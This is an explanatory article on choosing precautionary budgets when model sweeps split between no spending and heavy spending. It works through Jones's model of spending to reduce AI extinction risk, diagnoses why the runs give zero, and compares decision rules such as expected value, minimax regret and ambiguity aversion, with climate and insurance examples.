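# Setting precautionary budgets when models split between heavy spending and none

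## When a model says to spend heavily or not at all

A precautionary budget is money that a government or other body spends now to make a possible disaster less likely or less harmful. Such budgets pay for sea walls, vaccine stockpiles and asteroid-tracking telescopes. Economists usually set them by cost-benefit analysis, using a model that links spending to harm avoided to find the budget that leaves society best off. For car crashes or house fires, analysts can take the model's inputs from long records. Disasters that are very rare or have never happened have no such records, so analysts have to use ranges of plausible values.

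The usual next step is a parameter sweep, in which the analyst runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. When a computer draws the values at random, this is called a Monte Carlo simulation. If the results cluster, the budget can be set within the cluster. But sometimes the best budget is zero in many runs, very high in many others, and low but above zero in only a few. Statisticians call such results bimodal, and someone still has to choose a budget.

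### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considered what share of national income would be worth spending each year, for roughly a decade, to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. His analysis produced a split of this kind.

The starting intuition comes from how US agencies value preventing one death when they write safety rules, which is at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). This figure doesn't account for whether spending would actually remove the risk, and most of the model deals with that question.

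In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The period lasts some number of years, and at the end of it extinction either happens or does not. If it does not, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life. Spending x lowers the probability of extinction according to this formula:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)·δ₀.

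The optimal budget is the one at which one more dollar would prevent one dollar of expected harm, or zero if even the first dollar would prevent less. Jones's version of the rule compares the pleasure lost by consuming a little less today with the value of the future life that the spending protects.

With mid-range inputs, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed the inputs one at a time. Halving the initial risk lowered the optimum to 8.3%, and assuming that spending could remove only a fifth of the risk lowered it to 5.9%, the lowest result. No single change brought the optimum near zero, so these tests alone would make heavy spending look like a safe recommendation.

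### Ten million runs

Jones varied all the uncertain inputs together in 10 million runs of the model, drawing each from a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely.

| Input | Middle value | Range in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
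| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk comes due | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also held fixed the assumptions that the person discounts the future by 1% a year and places no value on people not yet born.

The average best budget across the runs was 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was exactly zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and in between in the remaining 1.8%. The runs with a best budget of zero were roughly those in which the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

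It is unsurprising that only 1.8% of runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, because that band is narrow and the runs above it spread over tens of percentage points. The cluster of runs at exactly zero is more unusual. Without the zeros, the runs average about 12% of GDP (8.1 divided by 0.669). The 8.1% average therefore combines a large group of runs in which any spending is a waste with a larger group in which the right figure is typically about 50% higher than that average.

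More draws would not resolve the split, because with 10 million the sampling error on the 33.1% is already around a hundredth of a percentage point. The split comes from the model and the ranges Jones fed into it.

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which makes 8.1% about $2.5 trillion. Actual spending is far lower. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column that the Indian outlet DT Next reprinted in 2025, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese of a little over $100 million worldwide in the previous year. So in about two-thirds of Jones's runs, the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times what the whole world was spending, and in the other third, even $100 million was too much.

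Summaries of the result often leave out the split. The columnist wrote that spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in "almost every scenario". That is true of the cases where Jones changed one input at a time, but not of the sweep, where more than a third of runs fell short of 1%. Gilson did report that about one-third of the scenarios gave zero. Jones wrote of "most" scenarios, which is accurate, and has since been fairly relaxed about the exact figure. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson. By May 2026, in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he called a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, easy to justify. That is a defensible judgement about the sweep, but in nearly every run the best budget is either zero or at least three times that amount.

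### What the percentages do and do not mean

The share of runs, 33.1%, is the chance that we should spend nothing only for someone who believes the input ranges. A prior is the set of probabilities that a decision-maker gives to models or input values before further evidence arrives. Jones's uniform ranges work as a prior even if nobody believes them. They make an extinction risk of 0.1% exactly as likely as one of 1.9%, and they rule out a risk of 3%.

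Jones calls his range for the risk relatively conservative. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and both figures are well above the top of his range.

The value of a life is also disputed, and here the evidence favors spending less. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier agreed with Jones that society should be investing significantly, then examined what the United States has spent to guard against asteroids. Chevalier roughly estimated that about $3 billion of spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that is around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Chevalier does not conclude that lives are worth so little. The public may have trouble grasping very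 small probabilities, or may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Still, if a government valued lives as its asteroid spending implies, the model would recommend spending nothing in many more of the sweep's scenarios.

Analysts call a problem deeply uncertain when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Jones's problem seems to fit every part of this definition, because nobody has data on extinction from AI, the exponential formula was assumed for convenience, and people disagree about how much future generations should matter.

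Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made a similar point at a conference in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He praised the boldness of Jones's paper and noted the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. Jones takes the probability of catastrophe at each level of spending as given. Lashkari asked whether the calculation should allow for ambiguity aversion, which means giving extra weight to models that predict worse outcomes because the probabilities are in doubt. That would change the decision rule as well as the inputs, and could change the budget a great deal.

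### A small example with three worlds

Ten million runs are hard to picture, so this section uses a much smaller problem with the same difficulty. All figures are in billions of dollars.

Suppose that a disaster has an expected cost (its probability times the loss) of 100, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 or a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 10,000. Spending x on prevention cuts the expected cost to 100·e^(−x/10). This formula has the same shape as Jones's but assumes that all of the risk can be removed. Each additional 10 spent cuts the remaining expected cost to about 37% of its previous level, so budgets of 10, 20 and 30 leave 36.8, 13.5 and 5.0 respectively.

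Society pays for the prevention and for whatever harm remains:

total cost = x + 100·e^(−x/10)

The next dollar prevents 10·e^(−x/10) dollars of harm. At x = 0 that is ten dollars, an excellent bargain. The bargain gets worse as the budget grows, and spending should stop when the next dollar prevents just one dollar of harm:

10·e^(−x/10) = 1, so e^(−x/10) = 1/10, so x = 10·ln 10 ≈ 23

At a budget of 23, the remaining harm is 10 and the total cost is 33, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The total changes little near the optimum, at 33.5 for a budget of 20 and 35 for a budget of 30. Spending far too little raises it much more, to almost 66 at a budget of 5.

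All of that assumes a danger that is real and preventable. There are two other ways the world might be.

In one of them there is no danger, so the harm is zero whatever anyone spends. The total cost is then just x, and the best budget is 0. This case corresponds to δ₀ = 0 in Jones's formula.

In the other, the danger is real but spending does not reduce it. The harm stays at 100, so the total cost is 100 + x and the best budget is again 0. This is the case φ = 0 in Jones's formula.

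The best budget is zero in both of these worlds, so a list of best budgets does not show that people lose nothing in one and 100 in the other.

The example is simpler than Jones's model. His inputs vary smoothly, so a run can have a small danger or a weak remedy, while in the example each is all or nothing. In his model, each further dollar taken from consumption also does more harm than the last. This matters when the budget is a tenth of GDP, but hardly at all when it is $23 billion in a $31 trillion economy.

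The regret of a budget in a given world is its total cost there minus the total cost of the best budget for that world. If the danger is preventable and the budget is 0, the total cost is 100 when it could have been 33, so the regret is 67. If there is no danger and the budget is 23, the regret is the 23 wasted. The table gives total costs and regrets for the two budgets that are each best in at least one world.

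| World | Best budget | Total cost at 0 | Total cost at 23 | Regret at 0 | Regret at 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable danger | 23 | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| No danger | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| No remedy | 0 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 23 |

A sweep over these three worlds would return budgets of 23, 0 and 0. Each is correct for its own world, because each calculation takes that world as known. A finance ministry does not know which world it is in, so it needs a way to choose one budget for all three. It may find out which world it was in only decades later, or never.

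## Finding out why the runs split

A ministry whose model runs split between heavy spending and none should find out why before it picks a rule for choosing a budget. Sometimes the cause is a computing error, which a proper rerun removes. Sometimes it is a formula that an analyst chose because it made the algebra easy. The split is harder to deal with when the model works but people do not know, or do not agree on, what should go into it.

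### A first dollar that is not worth spending

All the zeros in Jones's sweep arise in the same way: the first dollar of spending prevents less than a dollar of harm. In his model the person chooses spending x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − risk(x))·βV

Here y is income, u is the satisfaction from consuming what is left, V is the value of the rest of life, and β reduces V slightly because it lies in the future.

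One more dollar of spending loses the satisfaction that the dollar would otherwise have bought, written u′. It gains the drop in risk that the dollar causes, written −risk′, multiplied by βV. At zero spending, the loss exceeds the gain when

u′(y) > −risk′(0)·βV

Each additional dollar takes away more satisfaction than the last and removes less risk. So if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none of the later ones are, and the best budget is zero.

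The exponential risk curve has a slope of −αφδ₀ at zero spending. Putting that in and dividing both sides by u′(y) gives

1 > α × φδ₀βV/u′(y)

The second factor is society's willingness to pay, meaning the most it would give up to be rid of the removable part of the risk, measured in years of income. The first factor, α, is the effectiveness of spending. Jones works it out from T, the number of years until the risk comes due, and ξ, the part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. The exact expression is α = −T·ln(1 − ξ), which is close to ξT when ξ is small. So the best budget is zero, roughly, when

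ξT × willingness to pay < 1

The left side is the harm, in dollars, that the first dollar prevents.

With the mid-range inputs, ξT is 0.5 × 10 = 5. To calculate willingness to pay, Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. This figure falls because the typical person is 40 and has 40 years left, but will have only 30 when the risk comes due. Ten years of discounting lowers it further, to roughly 120. Multiplying by the 1% risk, and by the half of it that spending can remove, gives 0.6 of a year's income. Multiplying that by ξT gives 3, so the first dollar prevents about three dollars of harm.

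Jones then asks what would bring the product below 1. Dividing either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending by five brings it to 0.6, which is enough to make the best budget zero. Dividing both by five brings it to 0.12. Jones adds in slides from August 2025 that dividing the initial risk by five would also make the best budget zero.

The shortcut ξT is rather loose in the middle of Jones's range, where it gives an α of 5 and the exact value is 6.9. The table shows both versions. The budgets in its first three rows are Jones's own, and the zeros come from the exact condition.

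| Inputs | Harm the first dollar prevents (shortcut) | Harm the first dollar prevents (exact) | Best budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mid-range | $3.00 | $4.20 | 15.8% |
| Removable share 0.2, not 0.5 | $1.20 | $1.70 | 5.9% |
| Effectiveness ξ 0.2, not 0.5 | $1.20 | $1.40 | 7.2% |
| Removable share 0.1 | $0.60 | $0.80 | 0 |
| Effectiveness ξ 0.1 | $0.60 | $0.60 | 0 |
| Both 0.1 | $0.12 | $0.13 | 0 |
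| Risk halved to 0.5% and removable share 0.2 | $0.60 | $0.80 | 0 |

Jones's one-at-a-time tests never came near zero, but he tried a removable share of 0.2, and 0.1 would have given zero. Making two of his changes together, as in the bottom row, also gives zero.

The best budget drops steeply at that edge. With the other inputs at their middle values, it is zero if the first dollar prevents $1.00 of harm and 1% of GDP if it prevents $1.09. A 9% increase in the estimated risk therefore raises the best budget from zero to more than $310 billion a year, which is why so few runs fall in between. Jones notes that his chart of the inputs that justify spending 0.5% of GDP looks almost identical to his chart of those that justify spending anything.

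Many runs give a budget of zero because spending can't be negative. Jones's rough formula for the best budget is willingness to pay minus 1/(ξT). With a removable share of 0.1, the formula gives 0.12 − 0.20, or minus 8% of GDP. Every run with a negative result counts as zero, whether the first dollar would have prevented 97 cents of harm or 2 cents.

The test is to record how much harm the first dollar prevents in each run and plot those values alongside the best budgets. If the values vary smoothly across $1, as they must in Jones's sweep because his inputs vary smoothly, the runs do not form two separate groups. In many of the runs where the best budget is zero, the first dollar then prevents only slightly less than $1 of harm, and modest spending would waste little. In the three-world example, by contrast, the gap is real, because the first dollar prevents $10 of harm in one world and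 none in the other two.

### A formula chosen for convenience

The condition u′(y) > −risk′(0)·βV applies to any risk curve with diminishing returns, but it can produce a zero only if the first dollar has a finite marginal effect. The exponential curve guarantees this, so switching to a different curve can remove the zeros altogether.

Suppose the example's danger is real, with an expected cost of 100 (in billions of dollars, as before), but the remedy is weak: a budget of 200 is needed to cut the harm to 37. With the exponential curve,

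total cost = x + 100·e^(−x/200)

The first dollar prevents 100/200, or 50 cents, so the best budget is 0. Now put a square root in the exponent:

total cost = x + 100·e^(−√(x/200))

Both curves put harm at 100 with no spending, 37 with a budget of 200, and close to nothing with unlimited money. They differ in how much harm the first dollars prevent. If s is √(x/200), the next dollar on the second curve prevents 100·e^(−s)/(400·s) dollars of harm. That grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the first dollar is always worth spending. The best budget is where the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm, which gives s·e^s = 0.25, so s ≈ 0.204 and x ≈ 8.3. The remaining harm is about 81.6 and the total cost about 90, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

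Under the second curve, even a trivial danger gets some money. If the expected harm falls from 100 to 1 and the remedy is the strong one from the original example (10 in place of 200 in the formula), the best budget is about $23 million, compared with exactly zero under the exponential curve.

No data supports either shape. Using the square-root curve means assuming that the cheapest measures are extremely good value, which is plausible where nobody has done anything yet. It is less plausible where the cheap measures have already been bought, and the world already spends around $100 million a year on AI risk. An analyst wants to know how much harm the next dollar would prevent on top of current spending, but Jones's curve starts from zero spending.

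An analyst can test for this by fitting a second curve of a different shape through the same known points and running the sweep again. If the exact zeros turn into small positive budgets, the formula produced the spike. Choosing the wrong curve causes a loss either way. In the weak-remedy case, spending 8.3 wastes about 4 if the exponential curve is right, while spending nothing forgoes about 10 if the square-root curve is right.

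### Thresholds and separate good policies

Jones's condition depends on each dollar doing less than the one before. That isn't true at a tipping point, a level at which a small further push causes a large change in the whole system. In *Moving Forward with Incorporating “Catastrophic” Climate Change into Policy Analysis*, a 2013 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Kopits, Marten and Wolverton borrow the example of a canoe. Leaning over a little tilts it, and leaning over a little more tips the paddler into the lake.

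Suppose prevention does nothing until the budget reaches 60 and then removes the harm completely. If the harm is 100, the total cost is 100 at a budget of 0, climbs to 159 at a budget of 59, and falls to 60 at a budget of 60. Budgets of 0 and 60 are both local optima, meaning that each has a lower total cost than the budgets near it. The budget of 60 is better here, but 0 would be better if the harm were 50.

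In a sweep where the harm is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100, the best budget is 0 in half the runs and 60 in the other half. Checking the first dollar would be misleading here, because that dollar prevents no harm in any run. Plotting total cost against budget for each run shows whether the cost has one low point or two.

Kopits and colleagues trace economists' awareness of this problem to a 1976 paper by Maureen Cropper on a pollutant that builds up until it crosses an unknown threshold and society drops to bare subsistence. Cropper found that such an economy could settle in more than one equilibrium. The same problem occurs in DICE, an integrated assessment model (one that combines the economy and the climate to compare the costs and benefits of climate policies) built by the economist William Nordhaus. *Multiple equilibria in a stochastic implementation of DICE with abrupt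 climate change* (Lempert, Sanstad and Schlesinger, 2006) examines it in a version of the model with chance events and sudden climate shifts.

The usual example of a climate threshold is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, added such a collapse to a model of the economy. They found that large cuts in carbon dioxide may be worth making to avoid or delay even small damages from the collapse. But when they treated the damages and the trigger level as uncertain, the best near-term cuts could be smaller. One reason, the example suggests, is that a planner who does not know where the threshold lies cannot be sure that spending 60 will do any good.

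*What are reliable climate change strategies* (McInerney and Keller, 2006) extended this analysis using DICE. When each uncertain input was set to a single average value, the best policy cut emissions steeply, by about 60% in 2155, then eased off to around 20%. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When McInerney and Keller instead looked for one policy to suit thousands of combinations of inputs, the best cuts rose steadily to about 30%. That policy barely changed the odds of a collapse, which were more than one in three over 150 years. Reducing the odds to one in ten required much deeper cuts, of about 80% within 60 years.

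Thresholds also cause computing errors. Many programs look for the best policy by starting somewhere and moving in whichever direction improves the result. In the example, a program that starts at 0 stays there, because every small step makes things worse, and one that starts near 70 finds 60. If runs start in different places, the sweep can split for that reason alone. McInerney and Keller warn that such methods can produce severely biased results in DICE. They used a search that tries many scattered policies at once, ran it from two starting sets, and accepted an answer only when the two results differed by less than 0.5%. When the searches disagreed, they switched to another method, and if that also failed, they discarded the result and started again. This check takes less effort than arguing over a budget, so it should come first in any diagnosis.

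A related problem arises when the full model is too slow to run thousands of times, so analysts fit a simple formula to a few runs and vary the inputs to the formula instead. Webster, Scott and colleagues point out in *Estimating Probability Distributions from Complex Models with Bifurcations* that existing methods for building these formulas break down when the model contains jumps, as models of the Atlantic circulation do. Analysts who use such a formula should rerun the full model near the suspected jump.

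Like Jones's curve, a threshold can be an assumption. Kopits and colleagues found that most economic models treat a climate catastrophe as an instant and permanent loss. The events that scientists describe mostly unfold over decades, centuries or longer. One study assumed that the West Antarctic ice sheet could melt in as little as 100 years, although no simulation had produced a collapse in under 1,000. The later PAGE09 model spreads the losses over 20 to 200 years, so an analyst can use it to check whether the runs still split when the harm arrives slowly. Where a threshold does exist, its position may still be very uncertain. *Managing the risks of climate thresholds* (Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger, 2007) describes the methods for locating the Atlantic threshold as still exploratory.

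### Disagreement about values

Some inputs depend partly on value judgements, so two analysts who agree on every fact about a disaster can still choose very different budgets. The discount rate, which sets how much less a harm counts for each year it lies in the future, depends partly on how much we think we owe to people who will live later. If the disaster in the example is 50 years away, its expected cost of 100 counts as 61 today at a discount rate of 1% a year. The first dollar then prevents about $6 of harm, and the best budget is 18. At 5%, the expected cost counts as less than 9, the first dollar prevents 87 cents of harm, and the best budget is zero.

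Over longer periods, the discount rate can decide the result. A loss of $100 trillion in 1,000 years is worth about $15 today at a rate of 3%, and about $37 trillion at 0.1%. At 3%, an ice sheet that takes a millennium to collapse therefore has almost no effect on an economist's calculations. Kopits and colleagues suggest that discounting may be part of the reason economists and scientists mean such different things by "catastrophe".

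Jones held his discount rate fixed but varied another value judgement, the weight given to people not yet born. In a second sweep he counted one future generation, the same size as the present one, which triples the value of what spending protects. The share of runs with a best budget of zero fell from 33.1% to 15.0%, and the average best budget rose from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP. More than half of the zeros therefore depended on giving no weight to future people, a moral position that many people would reject.

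A third sweep still excluded future people but let the initial risk go as high as 10%. The share of runs recommending no spending fell to 12.8%, and the average budget rose to 20.7%. The two changes have similar effects but call for different responses. Evidence could in principle narrow the range for the risk, whereas no measurement will settle how much weight future people should get. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treats both the discount rate and the choice of climate model as deeply uncertain.

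To find splits of this kind, modellers can hold the factual inputs fixed and change only the value judgements. If the budget switches between heavy spending and none, they should run the sweep once for each position and show the results side by side, as Jones did. Drawing discount rates at random along with everything else produces a single percentage that hides the disagreement. A minister could then read "33% of runs" as a purely factual estimate when it partly reflects ethical judgements.

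### Two kinds of zero

In the three-world example, one zero comes from no danger and the other from no remedy. Both kinds of zero also occur in Jones's model, but they are harder to tell apart there because his condition contains only the product φδ₀, the removable part of the risk. Suppose one run has a 2% risk of extinction, of which spending can remove a twentieth, and another has a 0.1% risk that spending can remove entirely. The product is 0.1% in both. With the other inputs at their middle values, the first dollar prevents about 85 cents of harm in either run, so the best budget is zero. But people in the first run face twenty times the danger, with an expected loss of almost two and a half years' income each, compared with about six weeks' income in the second.

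Jones did not break down the runs with a best budget of zero by initial risk, but his formulas and ranges allow a rough calculation. About three in ten of these runs, or about a tenth of all runs, have an initial risk above 1%, his middle value. Someone who hears that a third of the scenarios call for no spending will probably assume that the risk is low in all of them.

If the zeros come from a small danger, the next step is to check whether the danger really is small. If they come from a weak remedy, better estimates of the danger will not change the budget much, and the money should go into looking for a remedy that works. A zero from a weak remedy rules out only the measure in the model. Jones's slides list other possibilities for AI, such as slowing development or concentrating on narrow systems for medical research, and each would have its own effectiveness and its own return on the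 first dollar spent.

An unpreventable danger can also change spending on other things. Kopits and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Fisher and Narain in which a climate catastrophe ends the world. When cutting emissions could not affect the chance of catastrophe, the best policy was to cut less, because the future that the cuts would benefit may never arrive. This has the same effect as a higher discount rate. When the chance depended on emissions, the best policy was to cut more. Analysts who group both cases as "catastrophe risk" lose the fact that determines whether to cut more or less.

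To tell the two kinds of zero apart, the analyst records each run's expected harm at a budget of zero alongside its best budget. In the three-world example, the two zeros then appear as "0, harm 0" and "0, harm 100". Where the inputs vary smoothly, as in Jones's sweep, the analyst can also rerun each zero with a fully effective remedy and see whether the best budget becomes positive. For sweeps with too many inputs to check by hand, robust decision making has a statistical version of this search, called scenario discovery. The analyst also needs the harm figures for the worst-case rule, since a world with a large harm and no remedy can determine that rule's answer by itself.

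## Deciding whether the runs can be given probabilities

In Jones's sweep, 33.1% of runs give a budget of zero. That share is a probability only for someone who believes his input ranges, so a ministry needs to know how much it changes with different ranges, and whether there is good reason to believe any one set of them.

### How the ranges set the share

The table sets Jones's three sweeps side by side.

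| Sweep | Best budget is zero | Best budget is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2%, no future people | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk up to 2%, one future generation | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10%, no future people | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The difference between the first row and the last doesn't come from anyone learning more about AI. Smaller changes matter too. A rough calculation from Jones's formulas puts the share of zeros at about 46% if the maximum risk is 1%, and about 22% if it is 4%.

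The shape of the distribution matters as much as its limits. With the other inputs at their middle values, the best budget is zero whenever the initial risk is below about 0.24%. An analyst who doesn't know the risk could plausibly treat every value from 0% to 2% as equally likely, which puts 12% of draws below that threshold. An analyst unsure even of the order of magnitude could also make a risk between 0.002% and 0.02% as likely as one between 0.02% and 0.2%, or between 0.2% and 2%, which puts 69% of draws below it.

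Climate scientists have the same trouble. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, plotted twenty estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Some studies have two curves because their starting assumptions changed the answer. In one 2005 study, the first curve starts by treating all values of the sensitivity as equally likely, and the second starts by treating all values of quantities scientists can observe as equally likely.

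### The case for using probabilities anyway

The classic argument comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out six axioms for consistent choice. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should depend only on the circumstances in which their outcomes differ. If a sea wall and a flood-warning system would cost the same without a flood, the choice between them should depend only on what happens if a flood comes, regardless of the size of that shared cost.

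Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy all six axioms behaves as if they had a single set of probabilities and picked the option with the highest average utility. He derived the probabilities from the choices instead of assuming them at the start, so the theorem applies even when there are no data.

The three-world example shows what this means for a ministry that refuses to state a probability. Call p the probability that the danger is real and preventable. At a budget of x, the next dollar prevents 10·e^(−x/10) dollars of harm in that world and none in the other two. A ministry trying to minimise expected cost should therefore stop where

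p × 10·e^(−x/10) = 1

If the ministry wants the lowest expected cost, a budget of 5 fits a p of about 16%, a budget of 20 fits about 74%, and spending nothing fits any p up to 10%. In each case the ministry has acted on a probability, and not stating it makes it harder for anyone to object. If the ministry follows another rule, such as guarding against the worst case, p can't be inferred from its budget.

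The philosopher John Broome sided with Savage on climate policy in 2012. He wrote, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded," and advised doing one's best with the probabilities.

### The case against

The theorem requires a minister to have some probability but doesn't restrict its value, so one minister with a p of 5% and another with a p of 50% can both satisfy every axiom. Satisfying the axioms makes a minister's choices consistent, which is worth having, but it is a weak reason to trust the minister's probability.

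Critics also object that a single probability hides how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose one coin has landed heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses, and we know nothing about a second coin. Someone who had to give each coin a single probability of heads would probably say one-half for both. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, but Savage's axioms do not allow that preference. In *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Heal and Millner (2015) argue that the axioms are attractive individually, but that we should also judge them by the choices they lead to. They say that when the future of humanity is at stake, using a framework that makes us act as if we knew things we don't is at best bold and at worst dishonest. They still consider the opposite view defensible.

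Savage advised using his theory only in "small worlds", where people can work through the possible consequences before they choose, and suggested minimax regret when information is poor. A list of possible worlds may also be incomplete. According to Heal and Millner, nobody recognised until the 1990s that climate change could shut down the Atlantic circulation, so no weighting of earlier scenarios could have included that possibility.

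Averaging works better for election polls than for climate models, because polls are roughly independent and forecasters can check them against past results. Climate models share data and assumptions, so twenty of them don't provide twenty separate pieces of evidence, and we can't test them properly with only one Earth to observe.

The share of models that support a forecast can depend on arbitrary choices about which models to build. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes the 13 models that the firm Risk Management Solutions uses to forecast hurricane landfalls for insurers. The firm produced 12 of them by combining options. It took two ways of forecasting landfalls, made versions of each with and without sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, and then added two variants of each of these four models, based on rival explanations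 of past changes in Atlantic hurricane activity. Each explanation therefore appears in four models regardless of the evidence for it, so the share of models that use it reflects the firm's design choices and can't be read as a probability.

The firm weights its models by past performance, but that requires a long record and an agreed way of scoring. The Atlantic record has about 300 storms, roughly a third of them major, and at most 120 years of usable data. That is shorter than the 200-year period British regulators use when they require insurers to go bust no more than once in 200 years. Experts also disagree about how to score forecasts. The Australian weather bureau's website covers more than 50 techniques for checking probability forecasts, and there is no consensus on which to use when. The same problem lies behind the dispute over whether to weight climate models equally or by performance.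 Roussos and colleagues conclude that averages are reliable only when the uncertainty is known to be small, the data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar results.

Lashkari listed several possible biases in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Jones's range lies well below the survey's median, so these doubts are a weaker objection to his 2% limit than to the 10% one.

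### Bounds and sets of priors

Someone who rejects a single probability may still find that the evidence supports a range. The economist Charles Manski uses the term partial identification for cases where data and credible assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a set of values without singling one out. Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed treating disagreement among climate models this way, keeping the models unweighted and choosing a policy by minimax regret.

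In the example, suppose the evidence puts the probability that the danger is real between 30% and 50%, and trials suggest that, if it is real, the remedy has a 50% to 80% chance of working. Then p lies between 15% (0.3 × 0.5) and 40% (0.5 × 0.8), and nobody has to choose a single value within that range.

The economist Truman Bewley suggested preferring one option to another only if it does better under every probability in the set. With p between 15% and 40%, this rules out any budget below about 4 or above about 14, but does not rank a budget of 5 against one of 12. Heal and Millner consider the rule honest but very conservative, since it does not rank two policies even if 999 out of 1,000 plausible distributions favour one of them.

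Sometimes, though, a conclusion holds even at the end of the range least favourable to it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that a planner who accepted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimates of the risk, which are among the lowest of any expert's, would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is the value of removing the risk, and the best budget could be far smaller, or zero, if the available remedies are weak.

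Another rule, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, does give a single answer. It evaluates each option under whichever probability in the set makes that option look worst, then picks the option that does best. This is the form of ambiguity aversion that Lashkari raised for Jones's problem. The rule does not always favour heavier spending on prevention.

The same set of probabilities, ranging from 15% to 40%, can give different budgets depending on whether the doubt is about the danger or the remedy. If the remedy certainly works but the danger may not exist, the worst probability is the highest, 40%, because it means the most danger, and the rule gives a budget of about 14. If the danger certainly exists but the remedy may not work, the worst probability is the lowest, 15%, because it means the most harm that money cannot prevent, and the budget falls to about 4.

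Heal and Millner report a similar result for a simple model of climate policy. Greater ambiguity aversion raises the best level of emission cuts if cuts help most in the models with the bleakest outlook, and lowers it if cuts help least in those models. So a minister who asks for a "cautious" budget needs to know whether the doubt is about how serious the danger is or how well the remedy works.

A less extreme method, the smooth ambiguity model, gives each probability distribution a weight and penalizes options whose expected results vary a lot between distributions. It uses more of the available information, but the analyst has to supply the weights, which are as hard to justify as the original probabilities.

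### Matching confidence to the stakes

Applying any of these rules requires deciding how wide the set should be. Bradley points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most theories take its size as given. A narrow set may leave out the truth, while a very wide one can make almost any action look reckless.

The philosopher Brian Hill proposes letting the width of the set of probabilities depend on the stakes. The decision-maker builds a series of sets, each inside the next, starting with the best estimates. The wider the set, the more confident one can be that it contains the true probability. In Hill's examples, a small decision, such as boarding a bus without a ticket, can rest on the narrowest set, while a big one, such as building a nuclear plant near a town, needs a wider set. Expected-value rules treat a small decision and a big one alike if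 they differ only in scale.

*Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, applies this method to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. These reports attach confidence levels to probability ranges. In its fifth assessment, for instance, the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely to lie between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. A planner with a lot to lose should therefore not rely on the second finding. The method needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides.

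Roussos and colleagues worked through an insurance example with invented figures. An insurer sells contracts that each pay $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year, and ten models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%. The weighted average, 0.72%, gives a minimum price of $970 if the insurer spreads its capital costs over 20 contracts. Some underwriters distrust such averages and inflate them. Doubling the probability raises the minimum price to $1,690.

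Under Hill's method, the insurer starts with the best model and adds the others in order. It decides that its stakes call for medium confidence, which requires five models and gives a range of 0.68% to 0.76%. Pricing at the top of that range gives $1,010, so the insurer gets some protection against a bad average for far less than the cost of doubling.

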